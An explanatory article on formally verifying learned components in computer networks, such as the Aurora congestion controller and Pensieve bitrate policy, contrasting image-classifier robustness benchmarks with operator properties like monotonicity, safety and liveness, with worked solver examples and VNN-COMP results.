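# Formal verification of learned components in computer networks: checking operators' properties beyond image-classifier robustness

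## What is a learned network component, and what does it mean to verify it?

Formal verification of learned network components uses mathematical proof to check neural networks that make decisions inside computer networks. An operator states a requirement, such as "when most packets go missing, slow down". A program then either proves that the trained neural network meets the requirement for every input in a stated range, or produces an input on which it fails. Chip designers and programmers have used proofs of this kind for decades, but such proofs became practical for neural networks of useful size only around 2017. Computer networks are a promising application because the neural networks that researchers have proposed for them are small. From here on, "model" means the trained neural network, and "network" means a computer network.

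### Where models replace hand-written rules

A learned component is a model that replaces a hand-written rule. It takes a list of measurements and outputs a decision.

The best-studied decision is how fast to send. Senders on the Internet share links without knowing who else is using them or how much capacity they have. Sending too fast fills queues and loses packets, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. The algorithm that sets the rate is called a congestion controller. CUBIC, the default on Linux, cuts the rate whenever a packet is lost. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018) gives two cases where this rule does badly. On a 30 Mbps link that drops 1% of packets at random, CUBIC treats every loss as congestion and leaves much of the link idle. On a link whose capacity jumps between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds,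 CUBIC fails to keep up.

A controller that looks at recent history could in principle tell random loss from congestion loss and so make a better decision. Random loss stays the same whatever the sender does, while congestion loss rises with the sending rate. Jay and colleagues bet that training would find such patterns more reliably than people writing rules. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that CUBIC uses as little as 60–70% of the available capacity on changing wireless links and on fast long-distance paths, against 93% for a learned controller tracking a link of varying capacity. Those conditions suit CUBIC badly, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two would compare on an ordinary wired connection.

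Learned models can also be used for routing. Two sites usually have several routes between them, and traffic engineering is the task of deciding how much traffic each route carries. The conventional method solves an optimisation problem over a forecast of demand. Forecasts become outdated, and the calculation takes time on a large network, whereas a trained model can turn recent measurements into a decision in one quick pass.

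A traffic classifier labels packets, or whole flows (the packets of one connection), by type, such as video call, file transfer or attack. Encryption hides most of what the packets contain, leaving mainly their sizes and timings. There is no known formula for identifying an attack from these, so the task suits statistical learning. More generally, as Dethise, Canini and Narodytska (2021) observe in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, many networking problems have no optimal solution that can be computed in reasonable time, so a trained model could outperform the traditional method.

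### Aurora and Pensieve

Verification researchers have relied heavily on two published models, Aurora and Pensieve. Jay and colleagues built Aurora, a congestion controller. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) presents Pensieve, which chooses the quality at which a video player downloads the next few seconds of video.

Both are policies, meaning models trained by reinforcement learning, in which nobody supplies correct answers. The model receives a description of the current state, outputs an action, and gets a numerical reward based on what happens next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Later rewards matter here because a sender that transmits too fast fills a queue first and loses packets afterwards. When Jay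 and colleagues set γ to 0, training produced no useful policy; 0.99 worked best. The expected total is an average over the conditions met in training, which is a problem for anyone who wants guarantees, because a policy can have an excellent average and still choose an absurd action in a state that rarely came up.

Aurora works in short time slices. After each slice the sender computes three numbers from the acknowledgements it has received:

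- the latency ratio, which is the average delay in this slice divided by the lowest average delay in any slice so far;
- the sending ratio, which is packets sent divided by packets acknowledged;
- the latency gradient, which is the rate at which delay is rising or falling.

The model's input is a history of these triples, and its output is a single number a, which changes the sending rate r as follows:

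r_new = r·(1 + 0.025a) if a ≥ 0, and r_new = r / (1 − 0.025a) if a < 0.

An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, an output of −1 lowers it by about 2.4%, and an output of 0 leaves it unchanged. Many checks of Aurora therefore reduce to checking the sign of the output, a. The training reward was 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent.

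Pensieve has 25 inputs. Eight are the measured throughputs for the last eight chunks of video (a chunk lasts about four seconds), eight are the download times of those chunks, and six are the sizes of the next chunk at each available quality. The other three are the amount of video waiting in the player's buffer, the number of chunks left, and the bitrate of the previous chunk. The output is a score for each of six bitrates: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 and 4300 kbps. The reward goes up with picture quality and down with stalls and abrupt quality changes. A final step uses exponentials to turn the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so Dethise and colleagues could leave that step out of their proofs and reason about which score is highest.

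Nearly every result about Aurora applies to only one of several versions of the model, because a proof about one set of weights does not carry over to another. The original has two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons with the smooth tanh function, which many verification tools cannot handle. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, therefore replaced tanh with a simpler function and retrained the model, with ten slices of history and so 30 inputs. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, used another retrained version with three slices, nine inputs, much wider layers and an inverted sending ratio (packets acknowledged over packets sent). Both groups report performance comparable to the original's.

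### Why testing leaves a gap

The obvious alternative to proof is to test the model under many conditions, as Jay and colleagues did extensively with Aurora. They trained it on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps, but in tests it used nearly all the capacity of links from 1 to 128 Mbps. It performed poorly at a delay of 1 ms, because packet processing in the test set-up added about 1 ms of noise that the training simulator had left out.

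That episode favours testing, because the noise came from the model's surroundings and a proof about the model alone would not have revealed it. But tests cover only the conditions that somebody ran. With 30 inputs, trying every combination of just two values per input takes 2³⁰ runs, about a billion. Ten values per input takes 10³⁰ runs and still leaves the points in between unchecked. Eliyahu and colleagues conclude that tests can expose flaws but cannot establish that there are none.

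If a model passes enough randomly sampled tests, it is unlikely to fail often, provided that live conditions resemble the sampled ones. That assumption is hard to defend in networking. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes Aurora's training as involving one sender, one receiver and one link. On the Internet, routes change, other senders come and go, and an attacker may look for the conditions that sampling missed.

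### The verification query

A property is a statement of the form "if the inputs satisfy pre, then the outputs satisfy post". To check it, a solver searches for its opposite. The verification query asks for an input x such that

pre(x) holds, y = model(x), and post(y) does not hold.

If such an x exists, it is a counterexample, a concrete input on which the model breaks the property. If none exists, the property holds for every input that satisfies pre, even if there are infinitely many. A solver result of "SAT" (satisfiable) therefore means that the property is false, and "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) means that it holds.

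A toy congestion controller shows the whole procedure. Its only input is the loss rate x, from 0 to 1, and its output y is the change in sending rate:

y = 0.3 − 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.4).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, v). It leaves a positive number unchanged (the unit is then "active") and replaces a negative one with zero ("inactive"). Most models in this field consist of layers of these units, each applied to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. The model is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its output is a linear function of the input as long as the same units stay active.

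| Loss rate x | 0 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate change y | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Up to 40% loss, the controller behaves sensibly, speeding up when loss is low and braking harder as loss grows. Beyond that point the second unit becomes active, the formula simplifies to y = x − 0.9, and the controller brakes less as loss grows. For the property "if x ≥ 0.8, then y is negative", pre is 0.8 ≤ x ≤ 1 and post is y < 0, so the query is whether any x in that range gives y ≥ 0. Every x from 0.9 to 1 does. For example, at 95% loss y is 0.05, so the controller speeds up.

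In this example, the failures fill half the range, so a few random tests would have found one. The query is worth running when there are dozens of inputs and the failures occupy a tiny fraction of the input space.

The condition pre must also exclude inputs that cannot occur. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that Aurora's latency ratio and sending ratio are never below 1, and Dethise and colleagues give the example of a video player that cannot hold more video than fits in its buffer. Without these limits, the solver may return a spurious counterexample that the real system could never produce. The limits also speed up the search by reducing the range of inputs to consider.

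### How solvers answer it

Only the ReLUs make the query hard to solve. The rest is linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly even in large numbers. Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases, which the three main families of solver handle differently.

**Mixed-integer programming.** A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Dethise and colleagues use this route. For a unit with incoming sum v and output h, add a non-negative variable s and an indicator z that is either 0 or 1, and require

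h − s = v, with h ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0; if z = 1 then s = 0; if z = 0 then h = 0.

With z = 1 the unit is active and h = v. With z = 0 the output is 0 and v = −s, so the incoming sum cannot be positive. These are the two cases of a ReLU. The toy example has two indicators and so four combinations. Making the first unit inactive would require x ≤ 0, and making the second inactive would require x ≤ 0.4, but both contradict x ≥ 0.8. Both units must therefore be active, so the constraint y ≥ 0 becomes x ≥ 0.9, and the solver can return, for example, x = 0.95. General-purpose commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX can carry out this search. Zangooei and colleagues shorten it by first computing rough bounds on every unit. Units that are always active or always inactive within those bounds need no indicator, which is true of both units in the toy example.

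**SMT solving.** Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a logic engine, which handles the either/or choices, with a specialist procedure for arithmetic. Applied naively, it can try every combination of active and inactive units, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. With n units there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 280 trillion for a ReLU version of Aurora with the original 48 hidden neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made larger models feasible. Its method gives each unit separate variables for its incoming sum and its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would produce. It looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs any remaining mismatches, and guesses whether a unit is active or inactive only when repair keeps failing.

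On the toy example, the search might start at x = 0.8 with both outputs at 0. This gives y = 0.3, which meets y ≥ 0, but neither output matches its incoming sum. Repairing the outputs to 0.8 and 0.4 lowers y to −0.1, which breaks y ≥ 0. Raising x to 0.95 and repairing the outputs again gives y = 0.05 and satisfies every constraint, without a case split. Katz and colleagues applied the method to 45 prototype models for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs, about ten times the size earlier tools could handle. Eliyahu and colleagues obtained their results with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

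**Bound propagation with branching.** The remaining family never looks for a solution directly. It pushes a range of inputs through the model layer by layer and computes a range that is certain to contain every possible output. If the whole output range satisfies post, that is a proof. Take the toy on x between 0.80 and 0.84. The first ReLU lies in [0.80, 0.84] and the second in [0.40, 0.44], so

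- y is at most 0.3 − 2(0.80) + 3(0.44) = 0.02;
- y is at least 0.3 − 2(0.84) + 3(0.40) = −0.18.

The upper bound is above zero, so the result is inconclusive, although the true values run only from −0.10 to −0.06. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as independent, using x = 0.80 in one and x = 0.84 in the other. Branching reduces this error by splitting the range at 0.82 and repeating the calculation on each half. The upper bound is then 0.3 − 1.60 + 1.26 = −0.04 on the left half and 0.3 − 1.64 + 1.32 = −0.02 on the right. Both are negative, so the property holds on the whole piece. For a piece of width w, the upper bound exceeds the true maximum by 2w, so halving the width halves the error.

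Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2023, belongs to this family. It propagates linear expressions instead of intervals, which keeps much of the dependence that the toy calculation lost, and it processes many pieces in parallel. It can branch on the input range, as above, or on whether a unit is active. Zangooei and colleagues found that branching on inputs worked better for their queries.

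### What an answer is worth

A verification method is sound if every property it marks as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval bounds by themselves are sound but incomplete, as the result on [0.80, 0.84] showed.

Branching usually closes the gap, but the choice of what to branch on matters. The slightly different property "if 0.8 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, then y is not positive" is true, with y = 0 at x = 0.9. The plain interval method never proves it by splitting the input range, because however narrow the last piece is, its upper bound on y is 2w, where w is the width of that piece, and this is always above zero. Branching on the units proves the property immediately, because y is exactly x − 0.9 when both units are active.

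Mixed-integer solvers also introduce rounding errors because they work to a finite precision. Dethise and colleagues, whose set-up has a precision of 10⁻⁸, therefore call such solvers "essentially" sound and complete. An error of that size is harmless for a sending rate but could matter for a property that holds with no margin.

The larger obstacle is the time verification can take. Katz and colleagues stated that verifying ReLU models is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method of finding one, or ruling one out, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found and repaired flaws in the original proof, and identified the number of ReLUs as the source of the hardness. A follow-up, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), showed that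 the problem is hard even with a single layer and a single output. Restricting verification to a simpler class of models is therefore unlikely to avoid the problem.

Verification is still feasible in practice because worst cases are not typical and the models are small. Eliyahu and colleagues count 48 neurons in Aurora, 384 in Pensieve and 1,200 in AuTO, a system for optimising data-centre traffic, when the best tools could handle tens of thousands at most. They attribute the small sizes to the inputs, which an engineer has already reduced to a few meaningful traffic statistics, whereas an image classifier has to start from raw pixels. Verifying a policy over a sequence of decisions quickly erodes this advantage, because each further step adds another copy of the model to the query.

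Solvers can still run out of time. Zangooei and colleagues gave each query 600 seconds and recorded "unknown" when the limit passed, which leaves open whether the property holds. They ran both a mixed-integer solver and alpha-beta-CROWN on the larger of their two Pensieve models. Of the queries that at least one tool answered, about 60% were answered by only one. On the smaller model the share was about 35%. Running several tools is therefore useful, and an "unknown" may reflect the choice of tool as much as the model.

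## What do image-classifier benchmarks measure, and why is that not enough for a network?

Researchers have compared verification tools mainly on image classifiers, where the standard question is whether a slight change to a picture can change its label. That question is precise, and anyone with a set of labelled pictures can ask it thousands of times. A network operator needs to answer a similar question, along with several others that it doesn't cover.

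### Local robustness

The property behind the question is local robustness. Take an input x₀ made up of n numbers. The L-infinity distance from x₀ to another input x is the largest difference in any one of those numbers:

‖x − x₀‖∞ = max over i of |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|.

The inputs within distance ε of x₀ form a box centred on x₀, with sides of length 2ε. A classifier is locally robust at x₀ if every input in the box gets the same label as x₀. If the output is a number, the requirement becomes |model(x) − model(x₀)| ≤ δ for every x in the box, where δ is a stated bound. Both fit the verification query from the previous section, with pre confining x to the box. A counterexample is an input in the box that changes the label or moves the output by more than δ.

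*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes a typical set of such queries. It uses three models, with two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs, and a sample of 15 correctly classified test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each. Each model is checked on each image with ε at 0.03 and at 0.05, which makes 90 queries. At 0.05, every pixel can become lighter or darker by up to 5% of the full brightness range, independently of the others. Solvers had two minutes per query on the smallest model and five minutes on the other two.

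These queries are easy to write because they cover only correctly classified images. The label on a picture of a 7 serves as the specification, so nobody has to define what a 7 looks like. Restricting the inputs to a small box also keeps the search manageable. Eliyahu and colleagues count this focus on tightly restricted inputs among the main limitations of existing verification work.

### The annual competition

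The MNIST set was part of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. In 2021, seven of its nine benchmarks (sets of related queries) concerned image classification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much wider range. Judging by its descriptions, seven of the 24 main-track benchmarks test whether changes to pixels alter an image classifier's label. Those seven contain 903 of the track's 3,373 queries, or 27%.

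The share depends on which benchmarks are counted. Three more benchmarks test vision models against a slight camera movement, a sheared digit, and noise in an object detector's input image. Including them brings the share to 34%. A further 1,080 queries test whether a sentence classifier gives the same label throughout a box drawn around rewordings of one sentence. With those included, about two-thirds of the main track consists of checks around individual data points.

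Alpha-beta-CROWN won again in 2026. Its results on the seven image-classifier benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CORA | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
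| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tool solved 704 of the 903 image-classifier queries (78%) and 2,460 of the 2,470 queries on the other 17 benchmarks in the track. Image classifiers therefore account for nearly all the queries it failed to solve, partly because the proposers picked hard ones. For the ViT and CIFAR-100 sets, they removed images that a basic bound-propagation method could already verify. In the Challenging Certified Training set, three in every ten queries were ones that alpha-beta-CROWN had already failed to solve within 1,000 seconds.

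Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT queries. This result calls for caution because the proposers had also removed most images with counterexamples, and they acknowledge that an unsound tool might therefore go undetected. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

### NN4Sys, the systems benchmark

The competition has included a benchmark for computer systems, NN4Sys, since 2021. Its first version contained only learned indexes, which are models that predict a record's position in a database from its key. The prediction can be arbitrary for a key that is not in the database, so the benchmark divided the keys into intervals and required every key in an interval, present or absent, to produce a position within stated limits. This property differs in kind from local robustness because the intervals come from the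 application's needs, not from a sample of test inputs.

The 2026 version has eleven models and 194 queries. Two of the models are learned indexes, four estimate how many records a database query will return (cardinality estimation), and five choose bitrates for video streaming. All eleven must keep their prediction error within bounds. The estimators and the bitrate models must also be monotone, meaning that the larger of two inputs must produce the larger output.

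The proposers simplified some of these systems to make them verifiable. The original learned index is a tree of models in which the first model selects which of the others will answer. Solvers could handle this selection step only with difficulty or not at all, so the proposers trained a single larger model to replace the tree. A proof about the single model does not apply to the tree.

Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 194 properties, so the benchmark contains no real faults for a tool to find. Its developers also proposed the benchmark, with collaborators at Northeastern University. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, proved 184. PyRAT proved 163, NeuralSAT proved 121, and no other tool proved more than 37.

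NN4Sys covers only one of the decisions that matter inside a computer network, the choice of video bitrate. None of its models sets a sending rate, routes traffic or labels packets.

### A controller that is robust and wrong

The toy congestion controller from the previous section shows that local robustness can guarantee little. The slope of its output is −2 up to 40% loss and 1 beyond that, so changing the loss rate by 0.01 never moves the output by more than 0.02. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, the controller is locally robust at every loss rate from 0 to 1, which is a stronger result than any sample of test points could give.

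Yet this controller speeds up whenever loss exceeds 90%. Across the box of loss rates from 0.94 to 0.96, its output ranges from 0.04 to 0.06. The robustness proof for that box is correct, but it shows only that the controller will keep making the same wrong decision despite small errors in measuring the loss rate.

Changing one weight in the formula from 3 to 2 repairs the fault, and the output then stays at −0.5 for all loss rates above 40%. But both controllers pass the robustness test with the same ε and δ, so the test cannot be used to distinguish them. Checking the property "if x ≥ 0.8, then y is negative" does distinguish them, because only the repaired controller satisfies it.

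A test for changes in the output's sign, which treats speeding up and slowing down as two labels, would not distinguish the fault from correct behavior. With ε = 0.01, the faulty controller would fail this test near 15% loss and near 90% loss, where its output changes sign. Only the change at 90% is a fault, since the controller should switch at 15%. The test could also miss both zones, which would happen about 54% of the time with 15 loss rates chosen at random, as many as there are images in the MNIST set.

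An even simpler case is a constant policy, which ignores its measurements and always outputs the same number, so it is robust for any ε and any δ. If Aurora always output 0, the sending rate would stay wherever it started, whether the link was idle or collapsing. Image classifiers show a milder conflict between robustness and usefulness. The Challenging Certified Training set includes two versions of one architecture for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The version trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 labels 83.5% of test images correctly, compared with 57.2% for the version trained to withstand changes of 8/255.

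### How network decisions differ from labelling pictures

The toy controller passes the robustness test because the test doesn't specify what a sender should do at 95% loss. Unlike a picture of a 7, the state of a link usually doesn't come with a right answer. Aurora learned from rewards, and there is no list of correct sending rates to compare it with. A robustness test can therefore only compare the model with its own decision at x₀. If that decision is bad, the proof shows that the model makes the same bad decision throughout the box. Traffic classifiers are an exception because their training data have labels.

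The inputs are also less uniform than pixels. All 784 inputs of an MNIST model are brightness values on one scale, so a single ε means the same thing for each. Pensieve's 25 inputs include throughputs, download times, file sizes and the number of chunks left. A change of 0.05 means something different for each of these, and it is meaningless for the number of chunks, which is a whole number. Setting a separate tolerance for each input solves that part of the problem. In a Collins Aerospace benchmark for models that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, the tolerance is a percentage, between 5% and 40%.

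Giving each input its own tolerance does not help when inputs depend on each other. Suppose a video player took two seconds to fetch a 4.8-megabit chunk at 2.4 Mbps. A box that lets throughput and download time each rise by 10% includes the combination of 2.64 Mbps and 2.2 seconds, which implies a chunk of 5.8 megabits, 21% larger than the real one. A counterexample from that corner of the box may well be spurious. Similarly, a box around a recorded traffic flow can contain flows that no real connection would produce.

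A model also has to react to some changes in its input. Most pictures of a 7 look quite unlike most pictures of a 1, so an image classifier can switch between the two labels in a region where hardly any real pictures fall. Network measurements have no such empty region. A video player's buffer can hold any amount of video up to its capacity, so a model that picks a higher bitrate for a fuller buffer has to switch at some level that will occur in practice. Any state close enough to that level fails local robustness, even if the model is sensible.

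The size of a mistake matters too. In an MNIST query, mistaking a 7 for a 1 is as bad as mistaking it for a 9, but Pensieve's bitrates have an order. Choosing 2850 kbps when the link could sustain 4300 slightly lowers picture quality, while choosing 4300 when the link can carry only 300 soon empties the buffer and stalls the video. A test of whether the choice changed counts these two errors the same. The numerical version of robustness is better because δ limits how far the output can move, but it allows a move of that size in either direction, even though an unwanted increase does more harm than an unwanted decrease on a congested link.

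Labelling one picture has no effect on the next, but a sender's rate affects the queue and therefore the delay and loss that the sender measures next. Small errors can build up as a result. An Aurora output of 1 raises the rate by only 2.5%, but 28 such outputs in a row roughly double it. On the other hand, one bad decision may do no damage if the next measurement leads to a correction. Checking a single decision cannot show whether an error will build up or be corrected. It also ignores a constraint that Eliyahu and colleagues use in their checks. For a model like Aurora, the next input is the old history shifted by one place with one new entry added, so consecutive states cannot vary freely.

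Finally, an operator needs a guarantee for a whole operating range, because a sender might meet any loss rate between 0 and 1. The box around an MNIST image with ε = 0.05, by contrast, covers at most 0.1⁷⁸⁴ of all possible brightness settings. This small coverage hardly matters for digits, because almost everything outside the boxes is visual noise that nobody would submit.

Covering the range with small boxes is practical only for models with very few inputs. Fifty boxes of width 0.02 cover the toy controller's single input, but Aurora's 30 inputs would require too many boxes, just as testing them would require too many runs. The alternative is to cover the whole range in one query. VNN-COMP's small cersyve benchmark does this for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each of its 12 queries covers the entire bounded state space, whereas most other benchmarks, according to cersyve's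 proposers, use small regions around data samples. Three tools solved all 12 queries, proving six properties and refuting six, so whole-range checks are feasible, at least with so few inputs.

### Robustness to measurement noise

Local robustness still belongs in an operator's specification. Measurements of delay and loss contain errors, and an operator can reasonably require that a small error never cause a large change in sending rate. Aurora's trouble with packet-processing noise on very short links shows that such errors matter in practice.

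For a network, each input's tolerance should match the error in measuring that input, and the requirement should limit how much the output changes, rather than forbid any change of decision. In the toy controller at 15% loss, an error of 0.01 can turn a decision to speed up into a decision to slow down, but this is harmless because the output stays within 0.02 of zero.

Collins Aerospace's benchmark includes a roughly similar form of robustness as one of its three properties. The second is monotonicity around chosen points. The third is a set of if-then rules that require the prediction to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

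An operator would also want the noise requirement to hold at every state, not only at chosen ones. A solver then has to compare two runs of the same model on two nearby inputs, neither fixed in advance. The competition's original file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not directly express such a comparison, which may be one reason such benchmarks are rare. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version released in 2026 removes this restriction.

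One of the first benchmarks to rely on the new format contains 50 monotonicity queries about models for aircraft collision avoidance. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. The organisers published before they received a description of the benchmark, so its proposers may have chosen cases they knew would fail. Even so, all four tools could handle the comparison that monotonicity requires.

### Model size and difficulty

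Properties over wide ranges are harder to check than properties over small boxes, but models for networks are smaller, which makes them easier to check. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues compiled neuron counts for several learned systems. The table compares some of these with the ReLU counts that Bak and colleagues give for vision models in the 2021 competition.

| Model (figures from 2021) | Task | Neurons or ReLUs |
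|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | allocating computing resources | 20 |
| Aurora | congestion control | 48 |
| Pensieve | choosing video bitrates | 384 |
| NeuroCuts | packet classification | 1,024 |
| AuTO | optimising data-centre traffic | 1,200 |
| Three MNIST models | recognising digits | 512 to 1,536 |
| Three CIFAR-10 models | labelling small photographs | 2,568 to 10,528 |
| ResNet-4B | labelling small photographs | 14,436 |

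The systems in the upper part of the table are early designs, so their sizes are not a reliable guide to newer ones. Zangooei and colleagues' Aurora is much wider, and the models in the 2026 version of NN4Sys have between 33,000 and 37 million parameters. The difference in the number of inputs is more likely to last. The versions of Aurora and Pensieve described earlier have at most 30 inputs, compared with 784 for an MNIST model and 150,528 for VGGNet16. A solver can make progress by splitting the input range when there are few inputs, but this is not feasible with 150,000.

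A neural network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, yet alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 queries about it, some of which alter only a single pixel. The same tool solved 61.5% of the queries about the vision transformers in the ViT set, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which concerns the stability of a small drone's controller, has only 275 parameters and six inputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of its queries, but no other tool solved more than nine.

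Part of the explanation is the width of the input range. Over a small input range, most ReLUs stay either active or inactive throughout, so a solver has few cases to consider. In the toy controller, both units are active at every loss rate between 94% and 96%. Over the full range from 0 to 100%, the second unit can be in either state, so the solver must consider both. A model with many units has many more of these cases, so an operator who wants a guarantee for every loss rate loses some of the advantage of a small model.

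## Which properties do operators need, and how are they written down?

A model can make an absurd decision in an obvious situation, react in the wrong direction, overreact to noise or get stuck. Ruling out each of these failures requires a different kind of property. The table lists eight classes of property. In the formulas, x is a state (the list of measurements the model receives), π(x) is the policy's decision in that state, and s is a shift in the measurements. R is a range of inputs, Y a set of acceptable outputs, B a set of bad states and G a set of good ones. The operator chooses the limits ε, d and α.

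| Class | Formula | Example | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bound | if x ∈ R, then π(x) ∈ Y | With one chunk in the buffer and slow downloads, Pensieve does not choose 4300 kbps | An absurd decision in an obvious situation |
| Monotonicity | if 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ εᵢ and all other shifts are 0, then π(x + s) ≥ π(x) − d | A rise in measured throughput does not lower the bitrate | A reaction in the wrong direction |
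| Robustness | if −ε·kᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε·kᵢ for every i, then −d ≤ π(x + s) − π(x) ≤ d | A small error in measured delay barely moves the sending rate | Overreaction to noise or tampering |
| Independence from inputs in a set L | if sᵢ = 0 for every input outside L, then π(x + s) = π(x) | Corrupted chunk sizes do not change the bitrate | One faulty measurement deciding the outcome |
| Agreement with a baseline β | −d ≤ π(x) − β(x) ≤ d | The sending rate stays within a margin of CUBIC's | Strange decisions in states that no other rule covers |
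| Safety | no run x₁, x₂, … reaches a state in B | A sender never holds or raises its rate under heavy loss | Reaching a bad state |
| Liveness | every run reaches a state in G | A sender on an idle link eventually speeds up | Getting stuck |
| Relative performance | cost of π(x) ≤ (1 + α) × lowest possible cost | The busiest link carries at most 10% more than under the best routing | Waste that breaks no other rule |

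The factor kᵢ gives each input its own perturbation limit. Dethise and colleagues set it to the width of the input's valid range, so ε = 0.05 lets every input move by up to 5% of its range. An operator worried about tampering could set kᵢ to 0 for inputs that an attacker cannot change.

Independence removes the limit for the inputs in L, so they may take any valid value, as might happen if a measurement were missing. It is desirable only for inputs that the decision does not need. For example, a video player that ignored throughput would be useless because it needs throughput to choose a suitable bitrate.

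Safety and liveness concern runs of decisions, in which each state leads to the next. One cautious decision on an idle link does not violate the liveness property in the table, because the sender may still speed up later. A violation is a run that loops back to an earlier state without passing through a good one. Pensieve can never return to an earlier state, because one of its inputs counts down the remaining chunks. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore use "bounded liveness" for Pensieve, which requires it to reach a good state by a fixed step.

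Relative performance rules out policies that are well behaved but ineffective. A constant policy is monotone and robust, as Zangooei and colleagues point out, but it would use most links poorly. Checking relative performance requires a value for the best achievable performance. In routing, an optimisation program can compute this value for a given traffic demand, but a sender cannot do the same because the capacity of its link is unknown to it.

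### One formula for monotonicity and robustness

Zangooei and colleagues write both properties as instances of a single form:

for all x in X and all s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

Here X is the operating range, lᵢ and uᵢ limit the shift in input i, and f measures the unwanted change between the two decisions. This is a symbolic property, meaning that it compares the decisions on two related inputs for every x in the range instead of a few chosen points.

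For robustness, set lᵢ = −ε·kᵢ, uᵢ = ε·kᵢ and f(y, z) = |y − z|. For monotonicity, let one input rise by up to εᵢ and hold the others still. If the decision should not fall as that input rises, f(y, z) = y − z, which measures the fall. If it should not rise, f(y, z) = z − y. (The paper prints z − y for the increasing case, which must be a slip, since that would limit rises.)

For the toy congestion controller, the result of the check depends on the tolerance d. The controller's output should not rise as the loss rate rises, so f is z − y. With shifts of up to 0.01 and d = 0, the check finds the fault that the robustness test missed, because moving from 94% to 95% loss raises the output from 0.04 to 0.05. The repaired controller passes. With d = 0.01, the faulty controller passes too. Each small step stays within the tolerance, but sixty of them take the loss rate from 40% to 100% and raise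 the output by 0.6. A tolerance of zero avoids this problem because any large increase must include at least one small increase, which the check would reject.

Published checks use generous tolerances. When Zangooei and colleagues test whether higher throughput lowers Pensieve's bitrate, they count only drops of three or more levels, out of six, as violations. A two-level drop from 4300 to 1850 kbps would pass.

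The diffRL tool turns such a property into a verification query by joining two copies of the model, one fed x and the other x + s. If the policy chooses from a list, the tool writes one query for each forbidden pair of choices. For Pensieve, one query is satisfiable if some allowed x and s make the first copy choose 4300 kbps and the second 300 kbps. The throughput property needs six such queries and the robustness property twelve. A property holds if all its queries are unsatisfiable.

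The same form can express more specific properties. An operator can shift two inputs at once, for example to require that a sender slow down when loss and delay rise together. An operator can also exclude some histories from X. Suppose a model reads the last k bandwidth measurements and should lower its rate when bandwidth falls. One low reading after a steady climb may not justify a lower rate, so the operator can leave histories with such a climb out of X. To compare the policy with a baseline, the operator sets s to zero and replaces the second copy with the baseline.

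### Domain constraints

A property is an expectation that the model might fail to meet. A domain constraint is a fact about the system that always holds, and the solver assumes it while searching for counterexamples. Examples of domain constraints are the limit on buffered video mentioned earlier and the fact that Pensieve's previous bitrate must be one of six values.

Dethise and colleagues provide building blocks that let an operator state such facts without writing solver code. To restrict an input x to the values c₁, …, cₖ, their tool adds an indicator pⱼ for each value cⱼ. It requires that pⱼ = 1 exactly when x = cⱼ and that the indicators add up to 1. Other blocks fix an input, keep it within a range, or state that one output is the largest.

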